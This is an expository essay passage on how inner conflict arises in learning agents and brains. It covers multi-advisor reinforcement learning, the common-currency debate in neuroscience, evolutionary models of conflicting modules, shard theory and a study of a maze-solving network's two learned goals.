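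Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove the first half of this in a few lines. Take two Sarsa learners with rewards r₁ and r₂, and call the agent's next action a′. The sum of their targets is

r₁ + r₂ + γ × [Q₁(a′) + Q₂(a′)]

The arbitrator always picks the action with the highest total, so the bracket contains the highest total available. The whole expression is therefore the Q-learning target of a single learner whose reward is r₁ + r₂. The two learners' values always add up to that single learner's values, so an agent with two learners chooses the same actions as an agent with one.

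This result is a problem for the argument that having many rewards leads to inner conflict. The agent has separate reward signals and separate learners, and when it turns right towards water, its food learner still assigns a higher value to turning left. On a strict reading of the definition, that is an inner conflict. But it never makes the agent hesitate, turn back or do worse, because the total already gives each learner's values their proper weight. A dieter who worked this way would still have cravings, but they would never interfere with the diet.

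The proof requires the total reward to be the sum of the separate rewards, and the homeostatic reward usually isn't. The animal that was short of 3 units of food and 4 of water got a reward of 1 for the meal and 2 for the drink. If separate learners measured hunger and thirst, they would get rewards of 3 and 4. Thirst would no longer make food less attractive, so splitting the reward changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

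### When each learner expects to be in charge

Laroche and colleagues use a simple example to show what happens when each learner computes its values as if it would choose every later action itself. An agent has three options. Going left gives learner 1 a reward of 1 and ends the game, and going right does the same for learner 2. Waiting gives neither learner a reward and returns the agent to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9.

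Learner 1 gives left a value of 1 and right a value of 0. It gives waiting a value of 0.9, since the agent could wait one step and then go left. Learner 2 does the same calculation with left and right swapped.

| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learner 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of both | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| One learner with both rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The arbitrator's total is 1.8 for waiting and only 1 for moving to either side, so the agent waits. The totals are the same at every later step, so it keeps waiting and never collects either reward. A single learner that receives both rewards values waiting at 0.9, because it can collect only one of them, and moves at once.

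The figure of 1.8 counts two futures that can't both happen. Learner 1 assumes that the agent will go left after waiting, and learner 2 assumes that it will go right. In general,

max Q₁ + max Q₂ ≥ max (Q₁ + Q₂)

On the left-hand side each learner uses its own best action, and on the right-hand side both must use the same action. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for both. Any overestimate therefore occurs where no action is best for both, and it draws the agent towards such situations, which Laroche and colleagues call attractors.

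The waiting agent differs from Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophical legend that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty. The donkey's options are equally good, so tossing a coin would save it. A coin toss between left and right wouldn't help the agent, because it has calculated that waiting is strictly better than both. The agent can also wait when the rewards are unequal. If left were worth 5 and right still 1, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, more than the 5 for going left. With a discount of 0.9, the agent moves only when one reward is at least nine times the other.

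The example depends on each move destroying the other learner's chance. If going right instead brought the agent back to the start with the left reward still available, Learner 1 would value going right at 0.9, the total for right would be 1.9, and the agent would collect both rewards. Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can't get stuck like this if no action is worse for any learner than losing a turn. They add that few tasks meet this condition. Navigation doesn't, because moving towards one thing usually means moving away from another.

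In one example, an agent is two steps away from each of three pieces of fruit, which lie to the north, east and west, and there is a wall to the south. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of that step for the three fruits add up to 0.9 + 2 × 0.729, or about 2.36. Bumping into the wall keeps all three fruits two steps away and totals 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. The agent picks the action with the higher total, so it bumps into the wall for ever.

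The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man in which the researchers gave each possible fruit position its own learner. With a discount of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close, which it dodged perfectly. With a discount of 0.4, it played nearly as well as possible, because distant fruit hardly counted and it went for whatever was closest. But at 0.4, a reward ten steps away shrinks to about a ten-thousandth of its size, so when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the agent could no longer detect distant fruit. Learners that predicted the whole agent's behaviour did well at 0.9 and performed much better with noise.

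But predicting the whole agent is hard. Such learners are guaranteed to reach the best behaviour only if each one observes everything that any of them reacts to. A learner that tracks only hunger can't predict when thirst will take over. In Pac-Boy, each learner observed only the agent's position and one fruit, and the method worked even without that guarantee. Dividing up a task is attractive mainly because each narrow learner has much less to learn, but narrowing what a learner observes also makes it more likely to mispredict what the agent will do.

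The learners can also wrongly assume that future actions will be random. Their values then add up consistently and the agent doesn't get stuck, but it becomes too cautious. Laroche and colleagues expect such an agent to refuse to cross a bridge, because someone taking random steps on it would fall off. This looks a lot like a person who knows that a narrow footbridge is safe but can't bring themselves to cross it. A fear learner that ignored where the person planned to step would keep signalling danger all the way across.

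Whether any brain makes these mistakes is an open question. People sometimes leave two attractive offers open until both expire, as the waiting agent would. But they may be hoping for more information, which can make waiting sensible even for an agent with a single learner.

### Combining at the choice of action

*Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) lists voting and following the single highest value as ways for an arbitrator to choose an action without summing the learners' values. Following the highest value is a winner-takes-all rule, in which the learner with the highest value controls the body and the other learners' values have no effect.

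An animal might choose among three places. Place A is an open field with plenty of food, B is a burrow with no food, and C is the edge of the field, close to cover.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food value | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety value | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Strongest single bid | 10 | 10 | 6 |

C (the edge of the field) has the highest total because it is reasonably good for both needs. Under winner-takes-all, the animal goes to A (the field) or B (the burrow) and never to C, because neither learner gives C its highest value. Raising the value of C to 9 for both learners would bring its total to 18 without changing the outcome. The animal may also switch between A and B. If a little more hunger raises the food value of A to 11, the animal goes out into the field. If a few bites then lower that value to 9, it runs back to the burrow, although the edge of the field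 would have suited it better throughout.

Voting loses different information, because a ranking doesn't record how far each learner's second choice falls below its first. If each learner gives 2 points to its favourite place, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, all three places end up with 2 points. The totals would be the same if C were worth only 1 to each learner, which would make C a terrible compromise.

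But winner-takes-all works well in some cases. It would get the agent that waited for ever to move, since the strongest bid for left or right is 1 and the strongest bid for waiting is 0.9. Summing the bids failed there because both learners overrated waiting, but it works in the feeding example because the values are accurate. Van Seijen and colleagues note that following the highest value also works well for collecting fruit, where it sends the agent to the closest piece. It is a sensible rule when no compromise is available, such as when a predator attacks.

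When people walk, they seem to compromise between goals by adding up their values. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 25 students cross a virtual room that contained a path, blue spheres to collect and red cubes to avoid, with instructions that changed which of these mattered. In their model, every object has a value that fades with distance, and the walker moves in the direction with the best total. The researchers used the students' movements to estimate the rewards and how quickly they faded. A simulated walker using these estimates then reproduced human routes through new arrangements of objects.

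The good fit suggests that the three goals shape a walker's path together, since a walker who pursued only the strongest goal at each moment would take a more jagged route. But it can't show that the brain has a separate learner for each goal, because one learner with a combined reward could choose the same path. The conflict was also mild, because people don't keep craving a blue sphere after they walk past it.

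Winner-takes-all selection comes closer to what the dieter experiences. The losing bid has no influence on the chosen action, so the learner behind it keeps bidding at full strength. Summing the bids usually gives the losing side something, such as a smaller portion or a place near cover. Without that kind of compromise, the agent has to settle the same contest again every time the bids change.

### Does the brain have a common currency?

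An agent can add the values of food and safety, or compare them to see which is stronger, only if both are in the same units. Economists have long described people as if they measured everything on one scale of value, and many neuroscientists think the brain actually does this.

Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, argue for such a common currency. They report that a few brain areas appear to represent different rewards on one scale, and their analysis of many earlier studies points mainly to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the common currency, but they summarise findings that activity in this region and its neighbours rises with the value people place on money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery.

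A common scale should also work regardless of how an offer reaches the brain. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) scanned people as they chose between a lottery and a safe alternative. People saw some offers and heard others. A program trained to read an offer's value from brain activity in the visual trials could also read it in the spoken trials, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the value signal doesn't depend on the sense involved, but weaker evidence that hunger and fear share a scale, because every trial offered the same kind of choice.

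*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) accepts that brain activity rises and falls with value but doubts that it represents value. Whatever makes people choose something also tends to attract their attention and make them act more vigorously, so a signal for either would look like a signal for value. Some of the supposed value neurons also respond to comparisons. In the study that first reported such neurons, they responded more strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better, but a signal for the reward's own value shouldn't depend on the alternative. Defenders of the common currency can answer that neurons have a limited range of responses and adjust it to what is on offer. Hayden and Niv mention this possibility but think it simpler to say that the neurons represent preferences.

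They propose a stricter test, which, as far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried. If neurons represent amounts of value, they should respond to a new pair of 0.05 ml juice offers as they do to a single 0.10 ml offer.

Brains may not need to measure options on a common scale of value to choose between them. Hayden and Niv point out that someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't have to work out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first, and consider location only if rent doesn't settle the choice. Swarms of bees choose a nest site without any bee knowing the site's full value. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to bees, and each scout checks only three or four of them, badly. Scouts then recruit followers to competing sites until one site has enough.

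Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that brains learn directly what to do, without storing what each option is worth. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up always taking the third, so its tendencies to choose the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Its behavior is optimal, but nobody could tell from those tendencies that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

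One experiment fits this idea. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to pick the one from the losing pair, although it was clearly worth less. They had apparently learned to choose it without learning what it was worth. A theory in which the brain measures each value relative to its surroundings could probably explain this result too, but a theory with one fixed scale can't.

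Walasek and Brown go further and argue that no universal scale exists. Their example is a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while the other has 40 and 7. The committee can compare research with research and teaching with teaching, but Walasek and Brown think there is no fact about whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. People in this position have to choose on one consideration alone or use rankings.

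Combining the rankings of separate drives can lead to inconsistent choices. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose an agent's hunger ranks three places X, Y, Z, its fear ranks them Y, Z, X, and its desire for company ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three drives prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the agent decides by majority, it will leave any place it has chosen for another. An agent with a common currency for its drives could add up the strengths of the three preferences and stay in one place. If Walasek and Brown are right, some human indecision arises because people have no such currency, and more willpower wouldn't cure it.

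*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, a review of one of the disputed regions, takes a position between the two sides. It describes rewards as sharing a common scale but not a common currency. In one of the brain-scanning studies it cites, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range, so the brain could compare them. But the brain also has to keep track of which reward is which, because an animal that knows only that something worth 7 is available doesn't know whether to open its mouth or move closer to the fire. This position seems the most plausible of the three because it explains why value signals turn up so reliably and fits the recordings in which some dopamine neurons distinguished juice from banana.

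The dispute has less bearing on inner conflict than it may seem to, because it concerns how brains compare options, not how they learn about them. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning adds different kinds of reward together and so presupposes a common unit for them. This includes the alternative they favour, in which one general prediction error strengthens or weakens every action. A brain could therefore learn everything from one combined reward without using a common currency to choose. It could also have a common scale but several learners with separate rewards, as in Q-decomposition, and get stuck if each learner's value estimates assumed that it would control later actions.

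## Why selection for one purpose can favour conflicting parts

Many behaviours of people and animals look like the result of internal conflict, yet such conflict seems harmful. An agent caught between two rewards may collect neither, and a dieter who spends the evening resisting the fridge has less attention for anything else. An animal that weighed its needs once, acted, and felt no further pull from the option it had rejected would save that effort, so natural selection should have removed inner conflict long ago. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) address this puzzle in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*.

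Livnat and Pippenger analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the whole system serves a single purpose. A less surprising explanation is that conflict is an unfortunate by-product of having several reward signals.

This result depends on the animal's limits. Behaviour is a rule that pairs each situation with an action, and a single process of unlimited size could follow any such rule, including one that conflicting parts produce. Conflict can therefore be an advantage only when a single process with the same behaviour would need more neurons, energy or time than the animal has. Every system within the animal's limits then falls short of the ideal, and one with conflicting parts may come closest.

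Livnat and Pippenger conclude that conflict can emerge inside a collective even when selection acts on the collective alone. In their view, the parts can be selfish without being selected separately the way rival animals are.

Their result shows that a limited system can be best built this way, but not how many such systems are, or whether the human brain is one of them. A second paper undermines the assumption behind the puzzle, that selection should leave only flawless decision-making. *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (Livnat and Pippenger, 2008) models networks made of many simple components, as the brain is made of neurons. It shows that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, even the best possible decision-maker makes systematic mistakes.

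### Disagreement that costs nothing

Selection can also leave conflict in place because the conflict does no harm. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compare two ways of connecting three modules to form a decision-maker. In the unitary design, every module connects to every other and the network produces one response. In the modular design, two modules that are not directly connected each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own preferred action.

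Both designs start with the best action built in, then accumulate mostly harmful mutations over generations. Every mutation in the unitary design changes behaviour and reduces the number of offspring, whereas a mutation in the modular design has no effect if it occurs in the adviser whose recommendation loses. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if both designs use the same amount of energy.

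They also give a numerical example, in which a mutation or its reversal happens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per generation, and each mutation that affects behaviour reduces the number of offspring by 2%. If the environment never changes, nearly everyone ends up taking the best action, but in 63% of the population the modules disagree about what that is. This disagreement doesn't affect what anyone does, so selection can't remove it.

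In a second version of the example, the best action alternates from one generation to the next and the animals can't detect the change. The share of animals with internal disagreement rises to 78%, and in any generation between 45% and 90% of the population take the wrong action. The conflict is somewhat useful here, though more to the population than to individual animals. When the best action changes, some animals already take it, and others need fewer mutations to do so.

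These modules come into conflict even though none of them has a reward or goal of its own. They all start with the same right answer and come to disagree through copying errors. Their conflict involves nothing like a craving. The proof that modules have an advantage assumes that every mutation in a unitary network alters behaviour, but a network with spare capacity might undergo some mutations without behaving differently. In a changing environment, selection favours the unitary design if it tracks the changes much more precisely.

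### Separate learners in a simulated world

Bisin and Iantchev's modules inherit their recommendations and never learn. Dulberg and colleagues compared agents that have to learn everything within one life. Their simulated world is a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square. Each agent has four internal levels, such as water and blood sugar, which start at 0.5 and have a set-point of 5. When an agent enters a cell, each level rises by the amount of the matching resource there, and every step lowers each level by 0.004.

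A level at its set-point takes 1,250 steps to run out. The resources are never used up, but the agent has to keep travelling because staying in one corner keeps one level up while the other three fall. The agent starts in the middle, sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it, and has 30,000 steps to learn and live.

Dulberg and colleagues gave this task to a monolithic agent and a modular one. Both use deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn Q-values.

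| | Monolithic agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One | Four, one for each level |
| Weights in total | 1.09 million | 1.09 million |
| Reward | Fall in the combined deviation of all four levels | For each network, fall in the deviation of its own level |
| Input | Nearby resources and all four levels | The same, for every network |
| Choice of action | Highest Q-value | Highest sum of the four Q-values |

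The researchers tuned the discount factor for the monolithic agent, which did best at 0.5, and used that value for both agents. They scored both on how far the four levels deviated from their set-points during the second half of life. Both agents therefore had the same overall purpose, although only one had separate rewards.

A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so researchers usually make it move at random some of the time. In this experiment, the share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to 1% over a period that the researchers varied from one step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better when this period was longer. The modular agent did about equally well whatever the length, and with a one-step period it matched or beat the best monolithic agents.

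In another experiment, the researchers clamped one internal level at 20 from step 15,000, halfway through the agents' lives. The networks had never been exposed to that value. The modular agent, which had also reached stable levels sooner, kept the other three levels near their set-points. In the monolithic agent, those three levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between modules produces exploration. When water is the most pressing need, the water learner's values dominate the sum and the agent heads for the water corner. This exploits what the water learner has already learned, but it also serves as exploration for the food learner, which learns how much food there is on a route it would not have chosen. A monolithic agent has a single set of values, and if these are wrong, it depends much more on random moves to discover the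 error.

This would explain the first experiment well. The clamping experiment has another possible explanation, which lies in the reward formula. Dulberg and colleagues used Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward with n = 4 and m = 2, so the monolithic agent's D is the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. Suppose one level is 1 unit off and the others are on target. Correcting it lowers D from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. Now clamp another level at 20, which is 15 units too high. The same correction earns only

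√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

In the modular agent, the learner responsible for that level still gets 1. If the clamped level stays in the formula, the monolithic agent loses nearly all its reward for looking after the other three, which could explain why it doesn't recover. The problem would then be this way of combining rewards. An agent with one learner and a plain sum of the four rewards would avoid it and make a fairer comparison.

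A longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to various environments, including ones that change over time. Modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better with change. They also kept their levels stable as the researchers added more needs. The supporting analysis suggests that this is because exploration is built in and the modular design represents the task more efficiently.

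These simulations show that selection could favour separate learners, since an animal that keeps its body in balance survives, but they don't show that it did. The 2022 simulation uses a simple world with four interchangeable needs, and its only baseline is a standard deep Q-network. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for trying unfamiliar things, are an established alternative to random moves and might have removed much of the monolithic agent's disadvantage.

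The modular agent also uses the simplest form of arbitration, which is to sum its learners' Q-values. This can leave an agent stuck when each learner's values are calculated as if it alone will choose later actions, though a discount factor of 0.5 greatly reduces the problem. Dulberg and colleagues propose trying another learner that adjusts the weight of each drive as circumstances change.

### Genes with different interests

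In the explanations so far, selection improves the animal as a whole. But an animal's genes don't all spread in the same way, and some biologists have traced inner conflict to these differences.

A gene that makes an animal help a relative tends to spread if r × b > c, where c is the reproductive success the helper loses, b is the reproductive success the relative gains, and r is the chance that the relative carries a copy of the gene. Suppose a girl can help a half-sister who has the same mother but a different father. If she helps, she loses 1 unit of reproductive success and her half-sister gains 3. For a gene the girl inherited from her mother, r is ½, and ½ × 3 is more than 1, so helping spreads the gene. For a gene from her father, r is 0, so helping only makes the gene less likely to spread.

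This difference has an effect only because some genes work differently depending on which parent they came from. Haig (2002), in *Genomic Imprinting*, describes how a mother's or father's body can mark a stretch of DNA to cause this in the offspring. In mice, the father's genes particularly favour the growth of the hypothalamus, and the mother's genes favour the neocortex. Haig suggests that different parts of the brain may therefore favour different actions, and that theories of this kind might help explain why people sometimes find it hard to make up their minds. He admits that he has no good explanation for the pattern in mice.

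*Does intragenomic conflict predict intrapersonal conflict?* (2016) examines whether conflict between genes implies conflict in the mind. The proposal is worth taking seriously because a large share of the activity of imprinted genes is in the brain, and imprinting affects brain size and the growth of particular tissues. But conflict over growth need not produce conflicting motives. If one set of genes favours a larger brain region and another favours a smaller one, the result may be a region of middling size in a brain that has no conflict over whether to eat. Haig also suggests that the two sides are in different regions, but the evidence on hunger gives little reason to think that a craving and the effort to resist it divide so neatly.

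If the proposal is right, the conflict arises because the criterion for selection differs between genes in the same body, not because hunger and fear have separate reward signals. Haig lists other possible splits, such as those between genes in the nucleus and genes in the mitochondria, or between genetic inheritance and culture.

### A planner that evolution cannot fully inform

Jimenez-Gomez (2023), in *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, attributes inner conflict to the way information is divided within the mind. In his model, a person repeatedly gets the chance to break a social norm for private gain. On each occasion, breaking the norm adds y₁ to the person's fitness and keeping it adds y₂, so the person will leave the most descendants by keeping the norm whenever y₂ is greater than y₁.

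In the model, no part of the mind has access to both y₁ and y₂. An automatic system, System 1, registers y₁ from cues outside awareness, such as hormones. A deliberate system, System 2, has access to y₂ because it understands the local norms, which change too fast for genes to encode. On each occasion, System 2 can exert an amount of self-control, m. System 1 treats m as an estimate of y₂ and follows the norm if m is greater than y₁.

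Evolution could give System 2 a preference for keeping every norm. By itself this would be useless, because System 2 would always exert as much self-control as possible, and the amount would carry no information. So evolution also limits the average amount of self-control. Jimenez-Gomez compares this to a school where the teachers like to inflate grades and the head limits the number of As. The teachers still choose who gets an A, so they have a reason to pick the most deserving students.

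He gives an example with two occasions and a total self-control budget of 1. The gain from cheating is random, with an average of 1, and distributed so that self-control of m succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−m). If the norm matters equally on both occasions, System 2 does best to use 0.5 on each, and succeeds 39% of the time. If the norm matters twice as much on the first, the best split is about 0.85 and 0.15, which succeeds 57% of the time on the first occasion and 14% on the second. System 1 learns which occasion matters more but not the absolute stakes, since stakes of 20 and 10 would produce the same split as 2 and 1.

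This problem goes away when there are many occasions. Suppose System 2 assigns a value of e^(y₂) to keeping a norm, which exaggerates the norm's true worth, and does so more as the stakes rise. The return on a little more self-control is then e^(y₂ − m). To spend its budget well, System 2 must equalise this return across occasions, so y₂ − m must be constant. If the average budget equals the average of y₂, that constant is zero, so m equals y₂ and System 1 can compare the two numbers directly. Jimenez-Gomez proves that as the number of occasions grows, the outcome approaches the best one evolution could achieve if one system knew everything.

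The result is a person who wants to keep every norm but regularly fails, mostly when failing benefits their genes. With more self-control, they would be better off by their own standards but have fewer descendants. This is closer to the dieter's situation than to the silent disagreement between Bisin and Iantchev's modules, because System 2's preference for the norm is just as strong when System 1 overrides it. Jimenez-Gomez adds that people now face stronger temptations than their ancestors did, so the self-control budget they inherited is too small even for their present purposes.

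The two systems in this model have different objectives, so it isn't an account of conflict within a single motive. But it doesn't assume that conflict began with separate drives for separate needs. Selection produces the difference in objectives because it can't give System 2 all the facts. If it could, an unbiased System 2 would do just as well and self-control would have no purpose. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) uses a similar division of knowledge to explain why people care about food for its own sake. Evolution has established that food is good, while only the individual knows where it is. Split information could therefore produce several rewards as well as a limit on willpower.

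The budget is the least secure part of the model. Psychologists used to be fairly confident that self-control runs down with use, an effect called ego depletion, and a 2010 review of the experiments supported it. Jimenez-Gomez reports that a later review, which corrected for small samples and unpublished results, found no effect. One replication in many laboratories also failed, although another found a small effect, and he considers the question open. Competition for a limited supply is easier to defend when the supply is energy. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that must divide limited resources among brain systems, each with private information about how much its task requires. These systems compete for resources, but they may not conflict over what to do.

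### What would carry over to a trained network

According to the argument about AI, an agent trained on a single objective will have no inner conflict. Livnat and Pippenger's result means that this can't be a general rule, because the systems they analyse also serve a single purpose. Limits on computation apply to neural networks as well as animals, since a network has a fixed number of weights and can do only so much arithmetic for each word it produces. If such limits favour conflict, a single objective doesn't rule it out, and the argument needs another premise, for example that the network is large enough for its tasks that conflict would save no computation. However, gradient descent might not find a design with conflict even where that design would be best.

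The other causes of conflict depend more on biology. No weight in a network has a separate line of descent, so networks have no equivalent of Haig's conflict between genes inherited from the mother and those inherited from the father. Mutations make modules diverge at random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. If part of a network has no effect on the score, its gradient is zero, so training on the score would not remove an existing disagreement there, but it would not create one through copying errors either.

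The Dulberg simulations carry over only if something separates the learners, because the researchers built four networks and gave each its own reward. A network trained on one combined reward corresponds to the monolithic agent, and it is uncertain whether such a network would develop separate parts by itself. *Selection processes for subagents* considers how selection might produce cognitive subagents that have distinct objectives, such as acquiring resources or delegating tasks, but still work together. But *Introduction*, an Alignment Forum post on what modularity is, points out that early networks built by genetic algorithms worked well without any recognisable modules, so selecting for performance does not reliably produce separate parts, let alone conflicting ones.

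However, parts can conflict even when they have the same goal. Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* describes the brain as having several overlapping ways of dealing with the world, which compete over how to solve the same problem. A habit and a plan could conflict in this way even if the same reward had trained both.

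## How one reward signal can produce competing dispositions

A reward strengthens an action in the situation where the agent took it, whether or not the new tendency is compatible with the ones that earlier rewards produced. The same reward can therefore produce many situation-specific tendencies, including both a habit and a plan. These tendencies can clash only if the situations that trigger them coincide.

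Suppose a robot earns a point for pressing the correct lever. A red light means the left lever and a blue light means the right one, and training never shows both lights at once. Training builds up a connection from red to left and another from blue to right, each with a strength of 2. If the robot chooses left with probability

e^(strength for left) / (e^(strength for left) + e^(strength for right))

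then a red light alone makes it press the left lever 88% of the time. When both lights come on, each lever has a strength of 2 and the robot chooses each half the time. If the blue light is 20% brighter, and this raises the strength for the right lever to 2.4, the robot chooses right about 60% of the time. The two connections favour incompatible actions, although one learner acquired both from one reward. A few trials with both lights on would teach the robot which lever to press, but until then no reward has ever favoured either answer.

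### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based a general account of motives, which they call shard theory, on this mechanism. A shard is a learned computation that influences decisions only in situations like those where reward strengthened it. One of their examples is a baby who comes to want juice.

In their account, most of the circuits in a newborn's cortex start out close to random, but the baby has an innate reward signal that responds to sugar. When the baby gets juice into its mouth, more or less by accident, the signal strengthens whatever computations led up to that. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, suggests one rule the brain might use: strengthen everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running before that. This rule would strengthen reaching for a juice pouch, but also any random twitch that happened at the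 same time. The twitch doesn't reliably lead to juice, so later rewards strengthen the reaching much more consistently.

The baby is now more likely to reach when it sees a pouch. If crying brings an adult with a pouch, the reward strengthens that earlier step too. Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, which gives it concepts such as juice, and the shard becomes attached to that concept. The older child wants juice itself, not the reward signal that juice sets off.

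Conflict arises when several shards are active. A child who sees both a bottle of juice and an interesting adult may reach for one, turn to the other, then turn back. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for plans, meaning that each shard influences which plan the child adopts. Past rewards determine how it does so. The theory has no formula for combining bids, so it doesn't predict which bid will win.

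A baby may have separate innate rewards for juice and company, but the sugar signal alone could produce a conflict. For example, a baby might get juice from the fridge at home and from its grandmother's bag at her flat. When the grandmother visits, the baby may start crawling towards the fridge, then stop and turn towards the bag.

A subagent with a utility function ranks every possible outcome and can plan to get the ones it prefers, whereas a shard may only trigger a movement that worked before. A shard may also be inactive most of the time, unlike the learners in Q-decomposition. Shards have to come from past reinforcement, while some theories of subagents allow for inborn ones.

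These differences affect when conflict occurs. Udell describes a drinker who alternates between binges and avoiding bars. When no alcohol is around, other shards control the drinker's planning and keep the drinker away from bars. Once a drink is within reach, the alcohol shard activates and takes over. A subagent that always wanted alcohol would have opposed the plan to avoid bars from the start. But Udell expects some shards to grow into planners. Someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school because they expect the environment to reinforce their egotism. Shards that plan that far ahead are much more like subagents.

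### Two goals in a maze

Shard theory doesn't define a shard precisely enough for anyone to identify one in a brain, but researchers can look for something similar in a small network. Turner and his colleagues tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023). They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore earned much the same reward, so training did little to favour one over the other.

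Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, in others it went to the top-right corner, and in a few it reached neither. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the square where the routes split, was right 82.4% of the time. Even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, the network was more likely to reach it when it was closer in a straight line, much as the sight of a drink affects the drinker.

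About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly map the maze, tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these 11 grids with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The move changed in only 11% when the replacement grids came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single number in one grid often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

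This is good evidence that one reward can leave a network with two goals. It is less certain that the goals conflict, because the network could be switching between them like the careerist in Kokotajlo's if-else compromise. One result suggests that they act together. The researchers found it harder to steer the network towards places far from the route to the top-right corner, apparently because the tendency to go to the corner still influenced it during the steering. But the study didn't test whether the cheese still attracts the network after it has set off for the corner, which a comparison with the dieter would require.

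### How much is innate?

Evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He reads it as claiming that people have a few crude innate rewards and learn everything else. His evidence is heritability, the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. He cites a review of studies of more than 14 million twin pairs, which found an average heritability of 0.49 across all traits. Political values are about 40% heritable. Miller adds that if genes only set up simple rewards before birth, their influence should shrink as people gain experience, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

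Pope replied that the theory concerns how genes influence values, and he guessed roughly that genes explain about half of the variation. Reward circuits can differ between people and keep acting throughout life. He compared this to an artificial agent, which behaves randomly at first whatever its reward function is, then reflects that function more as training continues. Another reader, commenting on Miller's essay, added that the innate reward function itself changes as the body develops, for example when sex drive increases at puberty.

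The reply answers the argument from heritability, because heritability figures don't show how genes have their effect. A gene could make someone sociable by building the motive directly or by making company more rewarding, so the figures don't support shard theory either. It is harder to answer Miller's broader complaint that a theory that starts from a few simple rewards may miss specialised motives that evolved to solve particular problems. If there are many such motives, more of human inner conflict comes from innate terms in the brain's reward function and less from the mechanism Pope and Turner describe. The example of the robot with two lights would be unaffected, since the robot has no innate motives and only one reward.

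### Habits and plans

Both goals in the maze network were tied to places. A single reward can also train two methods of choosing an action. A planner predicts each action's outcome and evaluates how desirable that outcome is now. A habit links a situation directly to an action that has worked there before.

Planning and habit can lead to different choices when an outcome loses its value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models an animal with two levers, each of which leads to a different food worth 1. Suppose the first food then becomes worthless. An animal that plans works out that the first lever now leads to a food worth 0, so it presses the second. An animal acting from habit relies only on how well pressing each lever has worked before, so it still favours both equally until it tries the first food again.

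Researchers use this difference in outcome-devaluation experiments to test which method controls an animal. For example, in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. At first every press produced a drink. Later a press produced one only after an unpredictable wait, which averaged 15 seconds for one day and then 30 seconds. This schedule weakens the connection between pressing and reward, which encourages habits. Some mice had two days on the 30-second schedule and others had seven.

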